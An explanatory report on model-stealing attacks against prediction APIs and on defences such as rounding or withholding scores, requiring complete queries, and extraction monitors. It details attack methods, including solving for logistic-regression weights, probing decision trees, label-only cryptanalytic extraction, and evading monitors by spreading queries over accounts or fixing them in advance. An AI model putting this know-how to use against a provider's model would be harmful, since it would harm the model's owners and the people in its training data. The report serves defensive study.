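# Query monitoring and fixed response formats as defences against model stealing

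## How answers from an API can give a model away

Model extraction, or model stealing, means using a machine-learning model's answers to recover its parameters (the numbers set during training) or to build a copy that behaves like it. This is possible through a prediction API, an interface that lets outsiders send inputs to a hosted model and receive its outputs without seeing the model itself. For example, a lender might send an applicant's details and get back "will repay" or "will default", or a programmer might send a question to a language model and get back text. Customers usually pay per query.

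Providers keep models behind APIs mostly because models are expensive to make. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of more than a hundred papers on model stealing, explains that experts often have to label the data by hand, and that the model then goes through repeated rounds of tuning and training on expensive hardware. Providers also have reason to keep models secret because a fraud filter works less well once fraudsters can study it, and because a model can leak details of the records it was trained on. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists evading such filters and extracting training data among the reasons for stealing a model, along with avoiding query fees. Most research on model stealing dates from that paper's attacks on commercial services, which exploited the services' handling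 of requests with missing inputs and answers that gave more detail than customers needed.

An attacker can copy a classifier through its API because classifiers learn from labelled examples and the API supplies labels. An attacker with unlabelled photographs can send each one to the API, store the label it returns, and train a new model on the pairs. The provider's model is called the target model, and the copy is called the substitute model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. This is a standard technique, but doing it without the consent of the first model's owner is a form of extraction.

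Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, tried this on a large image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Without access to those pictures, they trained substitutes on about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection, using the target's answers instead of ImageNet's own labels. Their best substitute classified 64.5% of test images correctly, compared with 62.5% for the same training on ImageNet's labels. The API's answers had therefore given the substitute some of the benefit of the private pictures.

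### Recovering parameters and copying behaviour

An attacker can work out the parameters of the simplest models from their answers. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as a₀ + a₁ × floor area + a₂ × age. Three suitably chosen queries give three equations, which can be solved for the three unknown parameters. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) states more generally that d + 1 queries are enough to recover all the parameters of a linear model with d inputs exactly.

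An attacker cannot recover a neural network's exact weights from its answers, even in principle. In the common kind of network that Jagielski and colleagues studied, doubling all the weights leading into a neuron and halving those leading out leaves the output unchanged for every input. At best, an attacker can build a functionally equivalent model, one that agrees with the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues came very close for small networks with a single hidden layer. Their copies matched the target on all 10,000 test images for networks of up to 50,000 parameters. At 100,000 parameters, the copies matched on 99.98% of the images and took about 1.2 million queries. The attack needed the network's raw scores at full 64-bit precision, and it did not extend to deeper networks. By 2024 other researchers had recovered a single layer of commercial language models from their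 APIs.

Most attackers settle for similar behaviour, which is usually measured by fidelity, the share of inputs on which the substitute gives the same answer as the target. For example, a target might label 180 of 200 test photographs correctly. A substitute that gives the target's label on 186 of the 200 has a fidelity of 93%. A substitute that labels all 200 correctly is more accurate, but its fidelity is only 90% because it disagrees with the target on the 20 photographs the target got wrong. An attacker who wants a free product cares about accuracy, but one who wants to rehearse an attack on the target needs a substitute that also reproduces the target's mistakes.

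Fidelity also depends on which inputs one tests. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the target's exact training images, a set of clothing pictures, and its training procedure. The copies still agreed with the target on only 93.4% of ordinary test images, because training involves chance. On random noise, agreement fell to 60.2%. The 93.4% is not a general limit, since their copies reached 97.6% on photographs of house numbers, but it shows that training a copy is different from recovering the model itself.

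### What the attacker has to work with

The first resource an attacker needs is a query budget, since queries cost money and take time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues include this budget in their definition of an attack. The attacker may make at most q queries, and the attack succeeds if, with at least a stated probability, it produces a model whose error relative to the target is no more than a fixed ε.

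The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how much data they hold that resembles the target's real inputs. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with a target that was 95.54% accurate. An attacker who had the target label a tenth of the training pictures got a substitute with 79.21% accuracy, and labelling half of them raised this to 92.09%. An attacker with no training pictures could still succeed by synthesising inputs, but the attack they tested used 20 million queries. They estimated that a random image has about one chance in ten million of falling in the region the target was built for. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures without labels. With 250 queries, an attacker who also learned from the unlabelled pictures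 reached a fidelity of 88.8%, against 53.6% for one who trained only on the 250 answered pictures.

Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat of model stealing. Commercial services would label all of CIFAR-10 for $2,000 to $2,400, while 20 million queries would cost $10,000 at $0.50 per 1,000, the minimum price Google set in 2016 for models that its users offered for sale. The argument is good for classifiers whose labels anyone can buy elsewhere, though Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data. It seems weaker for language models, whose long worked answers are harder to buy. *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (Google, 2026) describes frequent attempts by private companies to extract models.

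The third resource is accounts. An attacker may send all the queries from one account or spread them over many. If 100 accounts send 500 queries each, the attacker gets 50,000 answers without any single account looking busy. A query stream can therefore be the sequence of requests from one account, a group of accounts or a whole service, and the provider has to decide which to watch.

### A ceiling in bits

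Information theory puts a limit on what any of these attackers can learn. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Let R be the number of distinct responses the API can give. An attacker who asks n queries receives one of at most R × R × … × R, or Rⁿ, possible sequences of answers. Someone who receives one of N possible messages learns at most log₂(N) bits from it, and log₂(Rⁿ) is n × log₂(R). So

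**information revealed ≤ n × log₂(R) bits.**

*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) gives a short proof of the middle step for a program that turns a secret into an output. The leak is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, and equals it only if the secret fully determines the output and all outputs are equally likely. *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) analyses attackers who choose each query based on earlier answers. Such attackers can gain information faster, but the number of possible answer sequences is still Rⁿ, so the same limit applies.

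A classifier that returns one of ten labels has R = 10 possible responses, which gives log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits per answer. A two-class classifier might instead return a confidence score, the probability it attaches to a label, rounded to two decimals. The score for one class fixes the score for the other, so the possible responses are 0.00, 0.01 and so on up to 1.00. That makes R = 101, or about 6.7 bits per answer. The table lists other cases.

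| What the API returns | R | Bits per answer, at most | Bits in 1,000 answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two labels | 2 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One of ten labels | 10 | 3.3 | 3,322 |
| Two-class score, two decimals | 101 | 6.7 | 6,658 |
| Two-class score, five decimals | 100,001 | 16.6 | 16,610 |
| Ten scores, two decimals, summing to 1 | about 4.3 trillion | 42 | 41,955 |

The bound also gives a minimum number of queries. A model with 101 parameters of 32 bits each holds 3,232 bits. If all of those bits were unpredictable, an attacker would need at least 3,232 two-way labels, or 486 two-decimal scores, to determine them exactly. R has to count every distinct response the API might send, including error messages. The bound covers only what those responses reveal, so it doesn't limit what an attacker could learn by measuring the power consumption of the chip that runs the model.

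The number of possible answers sets an upper limit on how much each query can leak, but the actual leak can be far smaller. A password check returns yes or no, so it can reveal at most one bit per attempt. For a random 64-bit password, *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) calculates that an attempt reveals about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be "no".

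How closely an attacker can copy a model depends on the choice of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the example of a model that returns "no" below some threshold on a line and "yes" above it. An attacker who always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval can locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the line in ten queries, each of which yields a full bit of information. With random inputs, the same precision takes roughly a thousand queries, which together yield only about ten bits out of a possible 1,000.

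The bound also doesn't measure how useful the bits are. When Shafran and colleagues trained substitutes on real CIFAR-10 pictures, it made almost no difference whether the target returned all ten probabilities or only the label, although the bound is more than ten times higher for the probabilities, even when they are rounded to two decimals. The probabilities helped somewhat when the attacker had few real pictures and used very different ones to make up the rest.

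A 2026 experiment with language models also suggests that an API can hide every score and still let an attacker copy the ability they want. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a raw score, called a logit. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, trained a small open model on school mathematics until its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 44.6%, then tried to pass that gain on to a fresh copy of the original model. Showing the copy only the highest few logits at each position transferred 12% of the gain, and showing it all 151,936 transferred 56%. Ordinary written solutions transferred 96%, even though a written token can carry at most about 17 bits, far less than a full set of logits. The comparison is imperfect because the logits covered only the text of the problems,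 while the written solutions included the trained model's own working.

### Where the two defences act

The bound has two factors, and each of the two defences in this report works mainly on one of them.

Monitoring targets both the number of queries, n, and the choice of queries. An extraction monitor reads query streams and estimates how much they have revealed about the model, or whether they look like an attempt to copy it. The provider can then slow an account down, question its owner or cut it off. The bound also explains why counting requests is a crude form of monitoring, since ten midpoint queries reveal as much about a threshold as a thousand careless ones. Monitors also flag some honest customers by mistake. Researchers report these errors as the false positive rate, the share of legitimate users, requests or batches that a monitor wrongly flags.

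Format rules limit how much each response reveals and which inputs the API accepts. The response format is the set of fields an API returns and the precision of each. Dropping or rounding a field reduces what the response reveals, and the strictest format, the label-only response, gives only the predicted class. Tramèr and colleagues proposed such cuts as "prediction API minimization", along with rejecting incomplete requests, provided that honest applications can manage without what is lost.

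A completeness rule for an API applies to both queries and responses. The API answers only queries that supply every input the model expects. If a lender's model instead accepts a partial query, such as an application with the income field blank, an attacker can compare the answers with and without income and isolate its effect. Accepting partial queries need not change R, but it gives the attacker more questions to choose from, so each answer can come nearer to its ceiling. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call servers that answer partial queries and attach extra information "leaky", and exclude them from their definition of extraction because such servers make the attacker's job too easy. The API also returns the same set of fields in every response. If a confidence score appeared only for doubtful cases, an attacker could infer from its presence that the input lay near the border between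 two classes.

Providers have other defences as well, such as small deliberate errors in the outputs, watermarks that help to identify a copy afterwards, and lawsuits.

Query monitoring and fixed response formats fail against different attackers. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker who chooses all the queries in advance gets past monitors that look for suspicious patterns, though less informative answers weaken such an attack. Their method of recovering weights stops working under any of the usual format restrictions. Format rules can also make a monitor's task easier. Cutting a ten-class response from two-decimal scores to a bare label multiplies the minimum number of queries for a given amount of information by nearly 13, so an attacker who needs that information has to send more queries, which gives the monitor more to examine. An attacker who has good pictures and needs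 only the labels sends no more queries than before.

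## 2016: partial queries and detailed confidence scores

By 2016 several companies sold machine learning as a web service. A customer uploaded a table of data, the service trained a model on it, and the customer paid for predictions about new cases. Tramèr and colleagues reviewed five platforms: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, BigML (a smaller company that at first offered only decision trees) and PredictionIO, an open-source framework. All except PredictionIO returned confidence scores with their labels, Amazon to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places. Some also answered partial queries. Google and BigML let customers charge others for using their models, so a copied model could reduce the owner's income.

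The researchers attacked models over the internet that they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. They reported the attacks to the affected companies in February 2016. On Amazon, they copied a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries, and one that predicts a person's income bracket with 1,485. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so these attacks cost $0.07 and $0.15. On BigML, they copied a decision tree that rates loan applicants with 1,150 queries, and one that predicts how people like their steak with 4,013. Each of the four copies matched its target on every test input. The slowest attack took about 35 minutes, most of it spent waiting for BigML's replies.

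### Solving for the weights

Amazon's models were logistic regressions. A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, together with a constant called the bias. This gives a raw score z, which the model converts into a probability:

**p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)**

The model predicts "yes" if p is above 0.5. Anyone who sees p can reverse the conversion by computing z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each confidence score therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights and bias, as each predicted price did in the house example. For a model with d inputs, d + 1 suitable queries are again enough to solve for them.

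Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, income and savings withdrawn in the past year, both measured relative to the average customer. Its weights are 2 and −1 and its bias is 0.5, but the attacker doesn't know this. Three queries are enough to find out:

| Query | Score returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622459 | 0.5 | bias = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924142 | 2.5 | first weight + bias = 2.5 |
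| (0, 1) | 0.377541 | −0.5 | second weight + bias = −0.5 |

Subtracting the bias from the other two equations gives weights of exactly 2 and −1.

Tramèr and colleagues first tested this on their own computer, with two-class models trained on a range of public data sets. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. The attacker can pick the inputs at random in advance and send them as a single batch. The number of queries depends on the number of features in each input, not on the amount of training data, so a customer could have Amazon train a model on a huge data set and then copy it for the price of d + 1 predictions.

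When a model has more than two classes, each answer contains a probability for every class and so gives the attacker several equations. No formula solves these equations directly, but the attacker can solve them by gradual adjustment, much as one trains a model. For a five-class model with 530 parameters, 265 queries gave a fidelity of 99.96% and 530 queries gave 100%. Neural networks required more queries. One with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters was copied with 98.17% fidelity after 1,112 queries and 99.96% after 11,125.

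By default, Amazon's service transformed inputs before the model used them, which complicated the attack. It turned a category such as "married" into a row of zeros with a single 1, and it sorted numbers into bins that it encoded the same way. The attackers found the edges of the bins by varying one number and noting where the score jumped. Partial queries made the algebra easy because the service encoded a missing input as all zeros. A query with only one input filled in therefore gave an equation with only one unknown weight besides the bias.

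A copied model can also expose the people in its training data. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of a face recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. They then used the copy to reconstruct a recognisable image of each person. An earlier method that worked directly through the API would have needed about 800,000 queries for all 40.

### Reading a decision tree from the top down

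Equation solving doesn't work on decision trees, because their scores don't change smoothly with the inputs. A tree applies a series of tests to each case until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence score. Suppose a lender has built a tree from 1,000 past borrowers, with three leaves:

- Income above $30,000: 540 of 600 borrowers repaid, so the answer is "repay, 0.90".
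- Lower income, homeowner: 76 of 100 repaid, so the answer is "repay, 0.76".
- Lower income, renter: 216 of 300 defaulted, so the answer is "default, 0.72".

BigML's trees also stored an answer at every branching point, for queries that lacked the input needed to go further. In the lender's tree, a query without an income stops at the top, where 700 of the 1,000 borrowers repaid, and returns "repay, 0.70". A query with a low income and nothing else stops one step down, where 240 of 400 defaulted, and returns "default, 0.60".

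An attacker begins with an empty query and gets "repay, 0.70". Filling in only the applicant's age or only home ownership leaves that answer unchanged. Filling in an income of $20,000 changes it to "default, 0.60", so the tree must split on income first. The attacker finds the $30,000 threshold by repeatedly halving the range of possible incomes. With income held at $20,000, age again makes no difference, but "owner" gives "repay, 0.76" and "renter" gives "default, 0.72". With an income above $30,000, neither of the other inputs changes the answer, so that branch is finished. If incomes run up to $128,000 and thresholds fall on whole thousands, the attacker has the entire tree after about 16 queries.

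BigML made this even easier because its responses included a field listing every input in the query and every input the tree had tested in answering it. The response to an empty query therefore named the input on which the tree split first.

If the API accepts only complete queries, the attacker never sees the answers at the branching points and has to work from the leaves. They start with an applicant whose inputs are all filled in, vary each input in turn to find where the answer changes, and repeat this at every new leaf. They therefore have to test irrelevant inputs such as age again at each leaf. The attacker also recognises a leaf only by its answer, so they can miss a split between two leaves that share a label and a score.

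Tramèr and colleagues ran both versions on eight trees that BigML's users had made public:

| What the tree predicts | Leaves | Distinct answers | Queries, partial allowed | Fidelity | Queries, complete only | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state, from tax records | 318 | 318 | 29,609 | 100% | 101,057 | 100% |
| Steak preference | 193 | 28 | 4,013 | 100% | 3,652 | 92.45% |
| Happiness | 159 | 113 | 2,752 | 100% | 7,434 | 99.98% |
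| Email importance | 109 | 55 | 4,081 | 99.81% | 12,888 | 99.13% |
| Spam | 219 | 78 | 21,808 | 99.70% | 42,324 | 87.20% |
| Loan risk | 26 | 25 | 1,150 | 100% | 1,722 | 100% |
| Medical charges | 49 | 49 | 1,788 | 100% | 5,966 | 100% |
| Bitcoin price | 155 | 155 | 7,390 | 100% | 31,956 | 100% |

For seven of the trees, the attack without partial queries took between 1.5 and 4.3 times as many queries as the attack with them. The steak tree was an exception only because its 193 leaves shared just 28 distinct answers, so the attacker overlooked many leaves and stopped early.

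### What requiring complete queries achieves

From the table, a completeness rule alone seems to be a modest defence. It hindered the attacker most on the steak and spam trees, where many leaves gave the same answer. Where every leaf had its own answer, the attacker still got a perfect copy but needed more queries. Even the largest attack, at 101,057 queries, would have cost about $50 at Google's minimum price.

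The rule also does little to protect logistic regression models. The attack on Amazon's digit model used only complete queries. For Amazon's other models, the rule would have kept attackers from getting the convenient equations with one unknown weight. But they could still use complete queries to work out how the model answers every other complete query, which is all they need for a working copy.

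The rule disadvantages honest customers whose data have gaps. A lender whose applicant hasn't stated an income has to guess one or do without a prediction. The provider could help by publishing typical values to fill in. With a tree, this would reveal much less than answering the partial query, because a filled-in query always ends at a leaf and never shows the answer at a branching point. The customer would still be worse off, because "repay, 0.70" describes an applicant with unknown income more fairly than the prediction for a typical income does.

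The rule seems to have been practical to follow. Chandrasekaran and colleagues looked at commercial services a few years later and found that most did not readily offer the partial answers and node identifiers that the tree attack relies on.

### Rounding the scores

Providers can also report confidence scores with fewer digits. If the lender whose model has weights 2 and −1 rounds its scores to two decimals, the attacker's three queries return 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38. Reversing the conversion gives raw scores of 0.49, 2.44 and −0.49, from which the attacker calculates weights of about 1.95 and −0.98 and a bias of 0.49.

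The copy's probabilities are slightly off, but its labels almost always match the true model's. The true model switches from "no" to "yes" along the line x₂ = 2x₁ + 0.5, and the copy along x₂ = 1.994x₁ + 0.5. If both inputs range from −1 to 1, the two models disagree on about one input in 2,300. The three rounded scores contain at most 20 bits of information in total, but that is enough to copy a model this small accurately.

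Rounding hinders the attacker more when scores are close to 0 or 1. A true score of 0.998 becomes 1.00, for which ln(p / (1 − p)) has no finite value, so the attacker learns only that the raw score was high.

Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks on multi-class logistic regressions with rounded scores. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference, so BigML's five decimals offered no protection. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attacks, but they still did far better than an attack that used labels alone.

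The results for trees were more mixed, because the attack uses the score to tell leaves apart and rounding makes more of them look the same. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. Against the tax and email importance trees, the attack kept working until the scores had only two decimals. For trees that predict a number, such as a medical charge, rounding the confidence score had no effect because the predicted number already identifies the leaf. The provider could round the prediction too, but that would make the product worse for customers.

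Many honest customers would never notice if scores were rounded to two decimals, but customers who rank cases would. For example, a bank that has time to investigate only the 50 most suspicious payments a day can't choose between 400 payments that all score 1.00.

### Returning only labels

The strictest of these rules is to return only labels, with no scores. The attacker then has no equations to solve and must instead find where the labels change. Of the several methods Tramèr and colleagues tried, the best general one trained a rough substitute model on random queries, asked the API to label new inputs the substitute was least certain about, and trained it again. For neural networks, choosing queries this way gave little benefit over random ones. The table compares the average results with those of equation solving, with costs at Amazon's rate.

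| Target | Queries with scores | Fidelity | Queries with labels only | Fidelity | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 100% | 827 | over 99% | $0.08 |
| Multi-class logistic regression | 260 | 100% | 26,000 | over 99.9% | $2.60 |
| Neural network, 20 hidden neurons | 5,410 | over 99.9% | 108,200 | 99.2% | $10.82 |

Withholding the scores made the attacks 20 to 100 times as expensive, but the attacker still paid less than $11. The extra queries matter more if the provider watches for them, and researchers soon built monitors to do this. Withholding scores also hurts honest customers more than rounding them does. A lender, for example, can no longer approve clear cases automatically and send doubtful ones to staff, because the answers don't show how confident the model is.

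Chandrasekaran and colleagues then showed that attackers needed far fewer labels than this. They noticed that an attacker faces the same problem as a researcher doing active learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to learn from as few labelled examples as possible by choosing them well. Any active-learning method that can generate its own inputs can therefore also be used to steal models.

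They tested such a method on a two-class linear model with 64 inputs. It took 900 labels, costing $0.09, to find the direction of the weights to within 0.0001 (as a distance between weight vectors of length 1). No method that works for every such model could use fewer than about 840 labels, because roughly 2⁸⁴⁰ directions in 64 dimensions can be told apart at that precision and each two-way label carries at most one bit.

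The newer attacks needed 5 to more than 200 times fewer queries than the earlier one to copy another kind of classifier, the support vector machine with a curved boundary. But their copies were three to four percentage points less accurate on three of the four data sets.

Decision trees were harder to copy from labels, and Tramèr and colleagues had not tried to copy them this way. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 244,188 queries to copy a tree that predicts income, compared with 18,323 for the older attack that used partial queries and node identifiers. The copy was 80.2% accurate and the target 81.2%. Their figures for trees measure accuracy, not fidelity, which is how often the copy agrees with the target. On the steak data the copy was 73.1% accurate and the target 52.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test cases.

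Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tested whether a provider could make the label-only rule work by giving some wrong labels. When the API flipped 40% of its labels at random, copying the 64-input model still took only 36,546 queries and cost $3.65, and no honest customer would accept that error rate. Answering each query with a slightly different, randomly drawn model defeated the active-learning methods, because it made the labels unreliable for the inputs those methods query. But simple random queries still produced a rough copy after about 10,000 labels and a precise one after about ten million, which would cost $1,000.

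All of these targets were small. Shafran and colleagues doubt that such low query counts carry over to complex models, because research on active learning reports much less impressive results for them. They attribute most of the reported successes to data the attacker already had. That objection is convincing for large image classifiers but less so for the linear models here, which the attackers copied using inputs they made up themselves.

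### Neural networks from labels alone

For years it was unclear whether labels alone could reveal the weights of a deep neural network. Before 2024, attacks that recovered weights from deep networks needed the raw scores at 64-bit precision, and the first label-only method that year handled networks with at most four hidden neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extended label-only extraction to a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters.

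Their method uses the shape of the border between two classes. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum and outputs either that sum, if it is positive, or zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function and the border between, say, "cat" and "dog" is flat. The border can bend only where some neuron switches. The attack therefore goes as follows:

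1. Find a point on the border by halving the distance between a "cat" input and a "dog" input.
2. Follow the border until it bends, which gives a point where a hidden neuron switches.
3. Collect many such points and group those that belong to the same neuron. Together they determine its weights, up to a scale factor and a sign.
4. Work out the sign, which says on which side of the bend the neuron is active.
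5. Repeat for the next layer, using the layers already recovered.

Carlini and colleagues recovered most weights to 18 or more bits of precision. Recovering the weights took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and recovering the signs took another 8.5. However, they tested the steps separately and did not carry out a full theft through an API. For each layer, they assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly. They computed the slope of the border from the model's internals instead of estimating it from labels. Their reported times also exclude grouping the points, which would have taken weeks if done naively.

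The bound in bits gives some idea of what a real theft would cost. At 18 bits per parameter, the network holds about 17 million bits, and a ten-way label carries at most 3.3 bits. If the network's bits were unpredictable, the attacker would need at least five million labels, which would cost $2,500 at Google's minimum price. That is slightly more than commercial services would charge to label all of CIFAR-10, and the stolen network was right only 52% of the time.

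Later work has questioned and extended the attack. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), Ito, Miura and Todo pointed out that some neurons in trained networks are almost always active. The attacker can't find the weights of a neuron that never switches, but can't ignore them because they affect every later layer. The number of queries needed to observe such a neuron switching can grow exponentially with the network's depth. They proposed inferring the missing weights from their effects on the next layer. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) sped up the extraction by several orders of magnitude with a faster way of grouping the points. It also extended the attack to LeNet-5, a small network of a type commonly used for images.

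The first complete theft of trained deep networks from labels alone came in September 2026. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) removed a major obstacle with a new method that finds the signs from points the attacker has already collected, without further queries. In a test with error-free data, this method got 506 of 510 signs right, while the method of Carlini and colleagues got 337 right from the same points. The full attack then copied networks with 64 or 96 hidden neurons, trained on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothes. The copies agreed with their targets on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

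These networks are tiny, and the attack depends on conditions that few commercial services meet. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network's layout, that the network is of the simplest fully connected kind, and that the API accepts any numbers as input and calculates with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with whole-number brightness values, would not meet the third condition. So for now, returning only labels seems to protect the exact weights of a large network quite well. It protects the network's behaviour much less, because an attacker with suitable pictures can train a substitute almost as well on labels as on probabilities.

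### Extra fields and explanations

Finally, Tramèr and colleagues targeted the extra information that APIs return with a prediction, such as BigML's list of tested inputs. Without this list, their attacker would have needed more queries to try the remaining inputs one by one at each branching point, but could still have identified from the scores which input mattered. An honest customer could also use the list, for example to choose the next question on a website that asks applicants one question at a time.

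Some extra fields reveal far more. In medicine, hiring and criminal justice, people increasingly want to know why a model reached its decision. One common explanation is the gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each input rose slightly. For pictures, software often displays the gradient as a heat map of the pixels that mattered most.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that an attacker can quickly reconstruct a model from its gradients. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights. Suppose the lender with weights 2 and −1 hides all its scores but explains each decision with the gradient of the raw score. The first explanation will be (2, −1), whatever the applicant's details. The attacker can then find the one remaining unknown, the bias, by binary search using only labels.

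Networks with one hidden layer are nearly as exposed. The gradient changes only when a neuron switches on or off, and the change gives that neuron's weights, again up to a sign. Milli and colleagues proved that for a network with d inputs and h hidden neurons, the number of queries needed grows as h × log h if the API also returns the network's numerical output. With outputs alone, it grows at least as fast as d × h. For 784-pixel images and 100 hidden neurons, that means roughly hundreds of queries instead of tens of thousands. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, training substitutes to match the target's gradients also cut the number of queries by orders of magnitude.

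One extra field in the response can undo a label-only rule because it can carry far more information than the label. A heat map of 784 pixels with 256 shades each can carry up to 6,272 bits, nearly 1,900 times as much as a ten-way label.

Explanations in plain words can also leak information about a model. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, for example "you would have got the loan if your income had been $3,000 higher". *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) analyses how attackers can rebuild models from such statements. For example, the same lender refuses an applicant at (−1, 0), and the smallest change that would bring them to the border takes them to (−0.4, −0.3). The shortest route to a straight border meets it at a right angle, so this one explanation reveals both a point on the border and the border's direction.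 The attacker can then work out the whole border without seeing any scores.

Providers who have to explain their decisions could limit the detail in an explanation, just as they could round a confidence score. If a provider names only the two most important of 20 inputs, in order, there are 380 possible responses, so each reveals less than 9 bits. It is less clear whether a rejected applicant would find that explanation adequate. Milli and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed measure of how good an explanation is, so it is difficult to weigh its value against the information it leaks.

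## 2017 to 2022: measuring how much a user has learned

Rounding and label-only rules apply equally to a customer's first query and their hundred-thousandth. A provider that could estimate how much each customer has learned could answer most customers without restriction and intervene only when one has learned a lot. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) proposed such a monitor, the first they knew of, in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service). It runs on the cloud company's servers and reads every query and answer. For each user it computes a percentage called the extraction status, and it warns the model's owner when a user passes a threshold the owner has set. The owner could also use the percentage to set prices.

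Kesarwani and colleagues concentrated on decision trees and offered two ways to compute the percentage.

### Information gain

In the first method, the monitor trains its own decision tree on one user's queries and answers, as an attacker would. It then checks how well this tree classifies a validation set of labelled examples supplied by the owner.

The check uses entropy, which measures how uncertain one is about the class of a randomly chosen example. If a share pᵢ of the examples in a set S belongs to class i, then

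**Entropy(S) = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)**

A tree T sends each example to one of its leaves. If nearly all the examples in a leaf have the same class, little uncertainty remains there. The information gain of the tree is the entropy before sorting minus the average entropy left in the leaves, where Sₗ is the set of examples that reach leaf l:

**Gain(T) = Entropy(S) − Σ (size of Sₗ / size of S) × Entropy(Sₗ)**

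The extraction status compares the monitor's tree with the owner's:

**Extraction status = 100 × Gain(monitor's tree) / Gain(owner's tree)**

In a validation set of 1,000 borrowers with the same proportions as before, 700 repaid, so the entropy is 0.881 bits. The lender's three-leaf tree sorts the borrowers into leaves of 600, 100 and 300, which lowers the average entropy to 0.618 bits, a gain of about 0.264. If a user has found the income threshold but knows nothing about home ownership, the monitor's tree has two leaves, one with 600 borrowers of whom 90% repaid and one with 400 of whom 40% repaid. Its gain is 0.212, and the user's extraction status is 80%.

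This user's copy would match the lender's model on 90% of the borrowers, because it is wrong only about the 100 homeowners with low incomes. The extraction status therefore does not estimate fidelity, although Kesarwani and colleagues found that accuracy and information gain rise together as a tree gets more training data.

The method depends on a good validation set. If nearly all its examples come from a few classes, the monitor can't measure what a user has learned about the others. The monitor also has to store every user's queries and keep retraining trees on them, which takes a lot of storage and computation on a busy service.

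### Coverage of the input space

The second method does not store queries. For each user and each leaf of the owner's decision tree, the monitor keeps only the lowest and highest value of each input feature among the queries that reached that leaf. These ranges form a box inside the leaf, and the volume of the box is the product of their widths.

Suppose a leaf contains applicants with incomes from $30,000 to $130,000 and ages from 20 to 70. A user's queries to this leaf span incomes from $40,000 to $90,000 and ages from 30 to 50. The box around these queries takes up half the leaf's income range and two fifths of its age range, so it covers 20% of the leaf.

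The monitor then adds up the boxes for each class and weights each class by p, its share of the training data:

**Coverage of a class = volume of the user's boxes in that class / volume of the whole class**

**Extraction status = 100 × Σ (p × coverage of the class)**

The monitor needs access to the leaf that each query reached. BigML also included this in its responses, but a provider can keep it internal. The method works only for numerical inputs, because categories such as "owner" and "renter" have no distance between them.

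The box is also a crude summary of what a user knows. Two queries in opposite corners of a leaf produce a box that fills the leaf, although the user can't be sure that everything between them belongs to that leaf. A user learns a leaf's label from a single query, but that query covers no volume.

### Users who may be pooling their answers

Both methods can estimate what a group of users would know if they shared their answers. The monitor trains one tree on all their queries to measure information gain, and combines their boxes to measure coverage.

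In a simplified example, a tree has four leaves that cover 50%, 25%, 15% and 10% of the input space. If a leaf counts as fully covered once a user has reached it, and each class's share of the training data equals its share of the space, the extraction status is the share of the space in the leaves the user has reached.

| Users | Leaves reached | Extraction status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% and 15% | 65% |
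| B | 25% and 15% | 40% |
| C | 25% and 10% | 35% |
| A and B | 50%, 25% and 15% | 90% |
| A and C | all four | 100% |

With a warning threshold of 80%, none of the three users would trigger an alarm alone. A and B together reach 90%, not 105%, because both know the 15% leaf. C knows less than B but adds more to what A knows, so the monitor would miss the best-informed pair by picking the two users with the highest individual scores.

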